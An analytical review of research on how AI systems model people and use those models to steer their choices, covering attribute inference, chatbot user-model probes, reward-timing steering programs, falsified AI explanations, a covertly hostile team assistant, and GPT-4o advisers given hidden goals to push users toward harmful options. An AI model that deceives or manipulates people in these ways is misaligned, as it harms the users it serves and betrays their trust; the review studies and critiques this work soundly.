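In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues studied how well language models make such inferences. They concluded that the models can infer personal data on a previously unattainable scale, and that anonymising the text did not effectively prevent this. Removing Dora's name and address, for example, would still leave the bus route. The paper also considers chatbots that draw out personal information by asking seemingly harmless questions.

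This makes it much easier to collect facts about strangers. A company that has a few pages of someone's writing may be able to guess many of the 14 demographic facts that Peng and colleagues used. In their tests, those facts gave nearly all the accuracy of a full personal record, but mainly because the full record added so little. The buyer would not learn much from either about what sets Dora apart from other women of her age and trade.

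### The user model inside a chatbot

A chatbot may also make such guesses in the middle of a conversation, without anyone asking for them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for them inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta that is small and old by now. At each point in a conversation the chatbot's internal activity is a long list of numbers, x. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple program that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

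p = σ(x · θ)

Here θ is the list of weights, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One probe might give the probability that the user is over 64, and another the probability that the user went to college.

To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose age, gender, education and social class were known, so they had language models play such users in several thousand invented conversations. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training. Those figures may overstate how well the probes work on real people, since a language model told to play a poor or elderly user probably drops more hints than a real one would.

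A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the chatbot might not use it. Chen and colleagues therefore added a multiple of a probe's weights to the chatbot's internal activity as it wrote its answers, and checked whether the answers changed accordingly. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions under two opposite settings, such as lower and upper class. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to its setting, and was right at least 93% of the time with the best probes. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With its user model set to lower class, it said there were no direct flights.

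The researchers built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users this picture of themselves beside the chat. Each of the four attributes starts as "unknown" and later shows a best guess with a confidence percentage. Users can correct a guess, or set it to something false, and see how the answer changes. The 19 people who tried it, mostly students and researchers, liked seeing the user model, and it helped them expose biased answers.

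A dashboard like this could help Dora notice if the assistant treated her differently because of her age or education. It would not reveal the timed note, because none of the four attributes covers a quarrel with her brother. Someone would first have to think of training a probe for anger on conversations with people known to be angry. The company could also train such a probe and keep its readings private.

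### Answers, associations and reasons

Park and colleagues examined how their copies arrived at correct answers. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four more. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The model can make such inferences about a person without representing how that person reasons. For the remaining half of the questions, it presumably had to rely on what similar people tend to say.

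The copies partly capture which opinions go together, but they exaggerate the connections. Among the real participants, the average correlation between political ideology and other attitudes was 0.26. It was 0.57 among copies given only demographic facts and 0.38 among those given interviews and surveys. If Dora called herself a conservative, a copy would be too likely to give conservative answers on her behalf about other issues.

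Centaur is the most disputed case. One of its tasks separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur never takes part in an experiment and only predicts how a story about one continues.

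The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a neural network can carry out a procedure that nobody built into it. Binz and colleagues also report that training Centaur on human choices made its internal activity better at predicting human brain activity. But two systems can have related activity without going through the same steps, so the critics seem right that nobody has shown that Centaur reasons like the people it models. Oh and Gobet defend such models as useful, but agree that the models explain nothing about how a person arrives at a choice.

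| System | Information about the person | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Interview copies (Park and colleagues) | Transcript, later also survey answers | Survey answers well; links between opinions, exaggerated |
| Survey twins (Peng and colleagues) | More than 500 answers | Answers, weakly; mostly what is typical of a group |
| Centaur (Binz and colleagues) | Earlier choices in the session | The next choice; reasoning disputed |
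| Attribute inference (Staab and colleagues) | Ordinary writing | Links between what people write and who they are |
| Chatbot user model (Chen and colleagues) | The current conversation | Links between kinds of user and suitable replies |

A better test of whether a copy represents someone's reasons is to change something in the situation and see whether the copy and the person react alike. Park and colleagues did this for groups by running five published experiments on both participants and their copies. The copies were good at distinguishing larger effects from smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.92, though five experiments are very few. But measured in standard deviations, the effects were typically 4.9 times as large on copies given interviews and surveys as on people, and 8.2 times as large on copies given only demographic facts. Part of the excess arises because the copies differ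 too little from one another, which makes their standard deviation small. A buyer who tested messages on copies like these might pick a fairly good one, but would greatly overestimate its effect.

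## Experiments that steer choices and perception with a learned model of people

Copies like those of Park and colleagues exaggerate people's reactions, so anyone who practises on one still has to try the result on a person. A few research groups have trained a program to predict people's choices, used it to work out how to steer those choices, and then tested the steering on people who hadn't helped to train it. Their tasks are much simpler than selling a share in a bakery, so the researchers could measure the results precisely.

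### Practising on an imitation

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built the closest laboratory version of the buyer's scheme. They began with records of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions, and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next move. This network is the learner model. It keeps a state x, a short list of numbers that summarises what the player has done and seen so far, and updates it after every move:

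xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here a is the player's last action, r is the reward it earned, and o is what the screen shows now. The network turns x into a probability for each possible next action. The researchers trained it to give high probabilities to the actions people took, much as Binz and colleagues later trained Centaur. But these networks were tiny, with states of three to ten numbers.

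Dezfouli and colleagues then froze the learner model, so that further play changed its state but not how it made predictions, and set a second program to play against it. This steering program controls what the simulated player sees or earns. It receives a reward whenever the player does what the researchers want, and learns by trial and error which moves bring it the most reward over a whole game. In the two-button game, training took up to 900,000 steps. They rejected training the program directly on people because people are slow and the program needs too many examples.

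In the last stage, a person takes the simulated player's place. The learner model no longer makes choices and only updates x after each of the person's moves. The steering program uses x to select its next action. This is closed-loop steering, because each action depends on how this person has responded so far.

### Two buttons and fifty rewards

In the first game, a player presses a left or a right button 100 times. After each press, a smiling or a sad face appears, and each smile is worth one cent. Before every press, the steering program secretly decides whether each button would pay if pressed. Its goal is to get the player to press one of them, the target, as often as possible. Paying for every press of the target would make that easy, so the rules require the program to place exactly 25 rewards on each button.

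The program can get around this rule because players never learn what reward the other button would have given. So a reward on the unwanted button doesn't encourage a player to choose it if the player is pressing the target at that moment. In the invented example below, Dora is playing and the left button is the target.

| Press | Where the program puts a reward | Dora presses | She sees |
|---|---|---|---|
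| 1 | Left | Left | Smile |
| 2 | Left | Left | Smile |
| 3 | Right | Left | Sad face |
| 4 | Right | Left | Sad face |
| 5 | Neither | Right | Sad face |
| 6 | Right | Left | Sad face |
| 7 | Left | Left | Smile |

Each button had three rewards, but Dora received a reward on three of her six left presses and none on her only right press. The trick works well over a whole game if the program can predict when she is likely to press left. If it assigns all 25 of the right button's rewards to moments when she has a 90% chance of pressing left, she will find only two or three of them. If she pressed at random, she would find about 12.

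Simulated games show several such tactics. The program tends to start with a run of rewards on the target button. Once the player has settled on that button, the program uses up rewards on the other one and places them on the target only occasionally, which saves rewards for later without changing the player's behaviour much. If the player strays, it briefly rewards the target more often. Some players try the other button, get nothing, and go straight back. For them, the program puts a reward on the other button immediately after the failed try, when they are about to leave it.

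The researchers tested the program on 157 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants pressed the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated player and 50% for an even split. About three-quarters of the simulated advantage over an even split (20 points out of 26.4) therefore carried over to people.

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new recruits may have differed from the 484 people in an earlier experiment whose data trained the learner model. Another possible reason, which they raise about the method in general, is that steering can push the learner model into situations that seldom arise in ordinary play, where it has little data to learn from and predicts badly. The researchers also chose the best of 162 trained versions of the steering program by its simulated score, which would favour any version that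 exploited the learner model's mistakes.

The whole method worked almost perfectly on an artificial learner. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate, Q, of what each button pays and usually presses the one with the higher estimate. After each press it moves that button's estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward r that it just received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The researchers trained a learner model on 1,000 simulated Q-learners, then trained a steering program on that model. The program scored 73.8% against the model and 73.4% against the Q-learning algorithm itself. This drop of 0.4 points was much smaller than the six-point drop when the program moved from a model of people to real people.

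The program that had practised on the imitation of people did much worse against Q-learning, at 55.2%. The program that had practised on Q-learning got 58.1% against the imitation of people. Dezfouli and colleagues ran both tests only in simulation. The tactic for players who go straight back probably explains part of the first program's poor result. If α is small, one unrewarded press hardly lowers a Q-learner's estimate, so the Q-learner may well press the unwanted button again and find the reward that the program has just put there.

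These cross-tests are the study's best evidence that a good model of the player matters. Against the same simulated player, a program with the right model got 76.4% and one with the wrong model got 58.1%. The 18-point difference is specific to this game, but it suggests that a buyer who tuned his campaign to the wrong sort of seller could lose most of the benefit.

The steering's effect on judgement is a little harder to classify. Players who come to prefer the target are drawing a reasonable conclusion from what they have seen. But a program selected what they saw by predicting where they wouldn't look, and this leaves them with the false belief that the target has more rewards. The steering is therefore manipulation on Noggle's account, and it is hidden, as Susser and colleagues require. It falls well short of override, because people still pressed the other button on three presses in ten.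 A player who knew that both buttons had 25 rewards would have had a good reason to press the other button more.

### Slips of attention and misplaced trust

The second game tests self-control. A player watches 350 shapes appear one after another and has to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, but not for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The steering program can choose when the rare shape appears, but it has to appear exactly 35 times. The program gets no information about how the player is doing, so the steering is open-loop.

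People made more mistakes with the rare shapes later in the game, which was a reason to put more of them near the end. But if they all came at the end, players would only have to concentrate for a short time. The program therefore spread the rare shapes over the whole game, with somewhat more towards the end.

The 139 people who played against the program made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that this may look modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a stripped-down task. The comparison could have been somewhat more rigorous. The researchers had collected the random-order data earlier, to train the learner model, and appear to have used the same 770 people for comparison instead of randomly assigning new recruits to one version or the other. They also excluded everyone who made 32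 or more errors.

The steering bypasses judgement more clearly in this game than in the other two. Players don't have reasons for pressing the space bar by mistake, so the steering can't have worked by giving them reasons, good or bad. The effect is small, at about two extra mistaken presses in 350 shapes.

The third game involves trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and decides how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then returns as much as it likes. If the investor sends 10, the trustee receives 30. Both players end the round with 20 units if the trustee returns 10, but if it returns nothing, it has 30 and the investor has 10.

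People played the investor and the steering program played the trustee. Its learner model was built from the games of 232 people who had played against a trustee that repaid at random. They generally invested more after a generous repayment, so a trustee maximizing its own earnings has to repay enough to keep the investor investing.

The researchers trained one program to earn as much as it could and tested it on 209 people. It started with high repayments and then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little in an early round, it sometimes returned as much as 75% to encourage them. In the last round, when the investor's trust could no longer earn it anything, it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than the random trustee.

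Another program, tested on 155 people, was trained to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. Like the greedy program, it built up trust early with generous repayments, because it can't equalize earnings if the investor sends almost nothing. Later it repaid roughly in proportion to what it received. The gap between the players' earnings was smaller than with either the greedy program or the random trustee. The same learned model of investors was used to exploit one group of people and to treat another group fairly.

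Dezfouli and colleagues compared their greedy program with a random trustee and with the fair program, but not with a simple rule such as returning half for seven rounds and then nothing. The game therefore shows that a program can discover the con artist's trick of being generous first from data, but not that the learner model makes the trick work better than it would for a person.

None of these programs knew anything about a player before the game began. The learner model is a population model, the same for everyone, and only its state x is individual, because it tracks one person's moves during one game. The state could distinguish a player who kept returning to the target from one who wandered, but it included nothing about their fears, their families or why they pressed a button. The stakes were also very low. Everyone received 40 cents for taking part, and the two-button game added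 at most a few dozen cents, though an investor who never sent anything would have collected $2.

To copy the method, the buyer would need records of hundreds of people who had each faced a decision like Dora's many times, a short list of possible moves, and control over everything she saw. An app that gives out points or discounts every day comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a single sale does.

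### A competition between models and hunches

Dezfouli and colleagues borrowed the two-button game from an academic contest. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to design ways of placing the rewards, with the same limit of 25 on each button. "Choice architecture" is an established term for steering people with general psychological principles, without changing what the options are worth. Dan and Loewenstein proposed "choice engineering" for steering them with a mathematical model of how people choose, and wanted to know which approach works better.

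Entrants could submit a fixed schedule, which places every reward in advance, or an adaptive program that responds to the player's choices. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, too many to test them all on people. An entrant with a good model of the player can search them in simulation rather than guess from a principle. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the difference with a simulated player that followed the Q-learning rule.

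| How the designer placed the rewards | Presses on the target |
|---|---|
| By common sense: target rewards first, the others last | 55% |
| Fixed schedule optimised for Q-learning | 64% |
| Adaptive program optimised for Q-learning | 70% |
| Fixed schedule optimised for a different model | 53% |
| Adaptive program optimised for a different model | 52% |

With the right model, the designer does much better than common sense, and adapting to the player helps further. With the wrong model, a rival account of how people choose called CATIE, the designer does slightly worse than common sense, and adapting doesn't help. These simulations couldn't show which model describes people correctly, so the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Mechanical Turk.

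Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein reported in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering, which uses a mathematical model, was the most successful of the fixed schedules at shaping behaviour in their task. Technion UK's press release *Beyond intuition* (2025) identifies the model as CATIE and says it significantly outperformed both Q-learning and intuition.

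But the best entry in the competition was an adaptive program based on a hunch that people might like a pattern they can predict as much as they like the rewards themselves. Two doctoral students had been trying out their fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had figured out the logic. One of the students recounts in *Behind RaCaS* that this gave them the idea.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the resulting program. It first rewards every second press of the target button, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, so that players who stay with the target can keep discovering how the pattern has changed. If they try the other button, the pattern stops and resumes only when they commit to the target again. The program places a reward on the other button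 at the same moment as one on the target, when a player following the pattern will certainly be pressing the target. It leaves any remaining rewards on the other button for the end of the game.

The 262 people who played against this program pressed the target 69.8% of the time, roughly five percentage points more than with the winning fixed schedule. The students entered two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result doesn't seem to be a fluke. The average player's preference for the target was 1.16 times the typical spread between players (the standardized effect size). If players' scores followed a bell curve, about one in eight would still have pressed the target less than half the time.

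These results don't settle whether models or intuition work better. An adaptive program has an advantage over a fixed schedule whether it is based on a model or on intuition, because it can respond to what the player does. Comparing fixed schedules with each other is fairer, but the winning model's lead there is disputed. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the students' best fixed schedule, also designed by intuition, got about 64% and wasn't significantly worse than the winner. That is compatible with the press release if other intuitive schedules did badly, and both accounts come from parties with an interest in the answer.

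The 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved looks less impressive beside the result two students got from a hunch about patterns. Both experiments used the same game and recruited from the same marketplace. Dezfouli and colleagues also had a neural network trained on hundreds of people, yet their result was practically the same. The experiments were separate, so this isn't a direct comparison, but I would still count it against the view that a learned model of people can find ways of steering them that a perceptive person can't. The network did save some thought, because it found its tactics without anyone having to be perceptive.

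Players lost very little money by being steered. They collected about 25 rewards on average, as they would expect to by pressing at random. The few who pressed the two buttons about equally averaged 28, against 24.6 for everyone else, so a strong preference for one button was associated with earning three or four cents less. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what attracted people to the target. It may have been the pattern, a feeling of control, or only the rewards, since the program hid so many on the other button that players earned more per press on the target.

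Steering in everyday settings seems to be much weaker. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. It put the average effect at 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. The effect in their own study was 1.16, almost 30 times as large. The tasks differ in many ways, but it probably matters a great deal that the program in the two-button game supplies all the evidence players have about the buttons, while a shop or government that nudges people controls only a small part of what they know.

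### Predicting who is easy to steer

Averages like 70% conceal large differences between players, and a manipulator would like to know in advance who will give way. George, Iyer and colleagues claim they can predict this in *Attractor Inversion*, which they presented at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, probably in a workshop. The abstract doesn't name the source of the data. But the paper studies a two-button game and a go/no-go game with steering programs, and replaces the type of network that Dezfouli and colleagues used, so it is probably a new analysis of their data, in which case it can't count as independent confirmation of their results.

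The paper fits very small networks, each with a state of only four numbers, to people's choices. These networks are simple enough to calculate where each would settle if the same event repeated forever, such as a player pressing one button and never getting a reward. The paper calls this resting point an attractor. In the two-button game, the attractor for unrewarded presses was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under steering. If these numbers are log-odds of pressing that button, as the paper's units suggest, they correspond to chances of 44% and 75%, so a steered player would keep favouring the button even after it stopped giving rewards.

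A shift in an attractor can overstate how much steering changes players' behavior. In the go/no-go game, the attractor for the rare shape moved from −2.81 to +1.32. Read the same way, this would mean that the chance of a wrong press rose from about 6% to 79%, but the players in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment made only about two extra errors. An attractor describes what a fitted network would do after an endless run of rare shapes, which no player ever sees.

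The claim about susceptibility rests on a correlation of −0.60 between a person's attractor before steering and how far steering moves them. The 36% of people who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. This correlation would be useful to a manipulator, but it may be partly an artefact. If the paper measures susceptibility as the change from before to after, people who scored low before would tend to rise and people who scored high would tend to fall, even if the two measurements were unrelated. If the two unrelated measurements also varied equally, the correlation between the starting point and the change would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. A convincing test would be to predict the behaviour of new players before anyone steered them.

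George and colleagues also propose an audit. An inspector would fit a small network to each user's recorded actions and rewards in an app, then calculate the attractor for unrewarded choices. If users' attractors had drifted outside the normal range, that would be a sign that the app was steering people through its rewards.

The idea is attractive because an inspector wouldn't need to see the steering program. But someone would have to measure the normal range in users whom nobody is steering, and an app that got better at one thing might shift its users' habits in the same way. The inspector would also need the company's records, and the company could run the same calculation on them to look for users who are easy to steer.

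### Changing the reasons an AI gives

The games so far steer people through rewards and timing. Many real decisions depend on advice instead, and an AI that gives advice often explains it. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, NeurIPS 2024) tested whether a model of how people use those explanations makes it possible to steer them by altering the explanations alone.

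In one of the four tasks, participants read a short profile of a person and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI gave its own answer and explained it by scoring how much each fact in the profile counted for or against a high income. In the other tasks, participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic.

Li and Yin first collected 15 ordinary decisions from each of 42 to 80 people per task. For each task, they trained one small network on these to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's answer and the explanation. Since everyone doing a task shared one network, these too are population models. They predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly.

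They then used the network to change the scores. In an invented example, the AI answers that a woman earns more than $50,000, and its explanation gives +0.4 for her education, +0.3 for her working hours and −0.1 for her age. The total of +0.6 clearly supports the answer. A manipulator who wants people to underestimate women's incomes could change the scores to +0.1, +0.3 and −0.35. The total is still just above zero, so the explanation agrees with the AI's answer, but a reader is more likely to overrule it. The method adjusts the scores step by step in whatever direction makes the network predict the decision the manipulator wants. It doesn't require access to the AI that gives the advice, so a company that only displays advice from another company's AI could use it.

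The researchers chose targets that would make people's decisions unfair. They steered participants towards predicting that men had high incomes and women had low ones, and that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. New participants then saw either the altered explanations or honest ones from two standard methods, with the same AI answers in every case.

The altered explanations made decisions more unfair, though not on every measure. Li and Yin compared false positive rates, such as how often people wrongly judged that someone had a high income, and false negative rates across groups. The gap in false positive rates grew significantly in the income and reoffending tasks, and marginally in the toxicity task. In the task about biased texts, the significant change was in the gap in false negative rates. The network predicted people least accurately in that task, at 65%,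 so even a rather poor model of people may be enough to push their decisions in a chosen direction.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as other participants rated the honest ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything wrong. This seems right when people have nothing to compare an explanation with, as in this experiment, where each participant saw only one kind.

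Li and Yin also used the same networks to help people. They altered explanations so that participants would accept the AI's answer when it was probably right and reject it when it was probably wrong. This made decisions significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. The participants didn't notice these alterations either, but they might have minded if they had known, because the explanations were still false accounts of why the AI had answered as it did.

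This experiment is closer to Dora's situation than the button games are, because it influences how people weigh reasons. An explanation looks like persuasion because it offers something to inspect and reject, but participants couldn't check whether the AI had really given education so little weight. They could reject a false score only by distrusting all the scores. The experiment doesn't show how much the learned model contributed. Li and Yin mention earlier work in which researchers misled people by altering explanations by hand, for instance by hiding sensitive facts, but didn't compare their method with it.

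*Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an attack on a team instead of a single person. An AI assistant works with several people who don't know that it is trying to harm the team. It learns a model of how their trust in one another and in the assistant changes, and uses it to influence the group's decisions. The researchers tried one model based on earlier psychological research and another learned from data, and both harmed the team. In the version published in 2026, Musaffar and colleagues add that the psychological model wasn't far behind the one learned from data, so general knowledge of how people behave achieved most of the effect, as it did in the choice engineering competition.

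### Pictures altered to fool machines

A program can also steer what people see, without any data about their choices, by using image changes designed to fool a vision network. Researchers can make such a network mistake a bear for a truck by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. They calculate the change from the network itself, not from a human brain, by working out which small adjustment to each pixel raises the score for "truck" the most.

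In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein describes an experiment that found otherwise. Participants saw two pictures side by side and had to say which looked more like a cat, though neither showed one. The researchers had altered one picture so that a group of vision networks would classify it as a cat, and the other so that they would classify it as a truck. A very small alteration shifted people's choices by about 2% to 3% towards the picture that the networks classified as a cat, and larger alterations had larger effects.

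When Sohl-Dickstein tried this on his audience, about 50% more hands went up for the "cat" picture than for the other. That effect is far larger than the one in the experiment, but people in an audience can see one another's hands, so the experiment's figure is more reliable.

Sohl-Dickstein takes the result as a reason to worry about machines that generate video, sound and text to suit one person's brain. The experiment shows that a network trained only to label pictures shares some of the quirks of human vision, which makes it a crude model of sighted people in general. But the same kind of alteration that can make a network label a picture as almost anything shifts only two or three in a hundred of people's choices, and only when they have to pick between two wrong answers. Nothing in the experiment suggests that people would mistake a bear for a truck, or that such a small bias would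 persist in a decision they had reasons to care about.

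## Experiments on chatbots that know something about the person they persuade

The steering programs in those experiments used rewards, timing, and altered scores and pictures. The buyer's assistant has to rely mainly on words, and language models can write persuasively even for readers they know nothing about. Some of the best-known experiments on AI manipulation can't show what a model of Dora would add, because they don't compare a chatbot that knows something about the person with an equally good one that doesn't.

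### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people take advice from an AI assistant on imaginary problems. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication. Others decided how to handle an emotional difficulty, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that might not exist and one that was cheap at first but required a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

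The three assistants were all based on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to help the user. The manipulative one had a secret goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, with 100 points for succeeding, 50 if the user chose another harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, including charm and guilt trips.

In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option 28.3% of the time with the neutral assistant, 61.4% with the manipulative one and 59.6% with the one that had the list of tactics. In the emotional problems, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, which would reduce the gap between them from 33 percentage points to about 27.)

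All three assistants were given the participant's scores on a short personality questionnaire. The two manipulative ones were also told to reason about what the user believed, wanted and felt, and about vulnerabilities linked to the user's personality. They may well have used the scores against people. But no participant talked to a manipulative assistant that lacked the scores, so the experiment can't show whether having them made any difference. It shows the effect of the hidden goal and the instructions that came with it.

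The tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices, and they may have made the assistant's manipulation easier to notice. In the financial problems, 28.9% of people who used the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who used the simpler manipulative assistant. Even so, most participants described both assistants as helpful.

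These effects are probably larger than they would be in real life, because the products had no brand names and participants spent no money and had little to go on apart from a short description and the assistant's advice. Still, the result suggests that an assistant Dora believes is working for her might do a lot of damage without learning anything from her twelve years of messages.

### Six facts about an opponent

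*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the value of personal information. In the study, 820 Americans held short debates against either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether the US should keep the penny. In some debates, one side received six facts about its opponent: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to tailor its arguments to these facts. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

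When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that its opponent would end up agreeing with it more were 81.7% higher than for a human debater without them. If 30 in 100 people would have moved towards a human opponent's view, about 44 would have moved towards GPT-4's. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher than the human debater's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Human debaters who received the same facts weren't significantly more persuasive than those who didn't.

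Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts better shows what the facts added. The odds were about 1.5 times as high with them (1.817 divided by 1.213). But each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, so this estimate is very uncertain. A rough calculation from the reported margins of error gives a range from practically no difference to more than double.

The final version of the study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), has 900 participants and nearly the same main result, 81.2%. It also reports that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than its human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding pairs in which the two were equally persuasive. Both figures express the same finding, because odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%.

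That percentage is probably the source of a much stronger claim in the press. A Daily Maverick article, republished from The Conversation, says studies show that personalised AI content is 65% more persuasive than messages from people or from AI without personalisation. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* had already reported that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive" than human opponents when it had their personal information.

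But the 64.4% figure measures how often GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human, leaving out ties. If the two were equally persuasive in 40 of 100 debate pairs, GPT-4 would win about 39 of the other 60 and the human 21. The figure doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved, and GPT-4 could have won mostly by tiny margins. It also compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it doesn't support the claim about AI without personalisation.

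### Personalisation compared with size, training and facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that did compare chatbots with and without personal information. The experiment tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again.

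The researchers personalised the chatbots in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's initial rating, and their explanation of it, into the chatbot's instructions. The second was to train chatbots on earlier conversations together with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each participant. The third was to use the same information to choose among several possible replies. On average, personalisation moved opinions by a further 0.43 points out of 100, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. No method in any of the studies added more than one point.

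| Change to the chatbot | Extra movement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Giving it information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in its basic training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, not only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 replies (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Letting GPT-4o hold a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.94 |
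| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a later one | 3.50 |

The average chatbot in the study moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation made it about 5% more persuasive, far less than 65%. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points of extra movement. If the claims caused that movement, knowing about the person had roughly the same effect as one and a half extra claims.

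Two of the strategies in the study depend on understanding the listener. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences in a sympathetic conversation. Both worked less well than telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could. The chatbots may have been bad at understanding people, so this doesn't prove that such understanding is useless for persuasion.

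The 0.43 points also leave out the effect of anything a chatbot learned during the conversation, so they measure the value of knowing things about someone in advance. Every chatbot could read several replies from the person it was talking to, and Chen and colleagues found that chatbots can infer attributes such as age and education from such replies. Adapting to the person may partly explain why conversations worked better than single messages, but a conversation also contains far more text than the 200-word messages.

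### Why the results differ

| Study | What the chatbot knew beforehand | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Personality scores | Hidden aim or neutral, both with the scores | About 30 percentage points more switches to a harmful option |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 with the facts or a human debater | Odds of more agreement 81.7% higher |
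| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 with or without the facts | Odds about 50% higher, very uncertain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes also demographic facts | The same kind of chatbot with or without the information | 0.43 points out of 100 |

The largest number in the table doesn't measure the effect of personalisation. Only the last two rows compare a chatbot that has personal information with one that doesn't, and their results may be closer than they look. Odds on a five-point scale can change a lot when many people change their answers slightly, and the smaller study's margin of error includes a very small benefit.

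The settings may also matter. GPT-4 had timed turns in a ten-minute debate, which limited how many arguments it could make, so knowing which ones to pick may have helped. Many of the political chatbots could cover several arguments in one reply, and if a chatbot can use them all, it gains less from knowing which would work best. Neither study tested this explanation.

Salvi and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments with written messages, which had mixed results. Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant gain from fitting GPT-4's political messages to people's demographics and politics. Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential, and Simchon and colleagues found a slight gain from fitting political advertisements to personality. Personality may be more useful than demographics, but with only three studies,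 the pattern could easily be due to chance.

### An advantage that disappeared at human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI chatbots keep an advantage over human persuaders when they write no more than a person does. They might be expected to keep it if they persuaded people by understanding them unusually well. The four pre-registered experiments included 18,978 text conversations in which AI systems or people tried to change a stranger's mind. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

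The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, compared with about 13 points for the AI systems. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how well each of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. These debaters didn't become significantly more persuasive.

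In the same experiment, the researchers slowed some of the AI systems down and shortened their messages to match the debaters'.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

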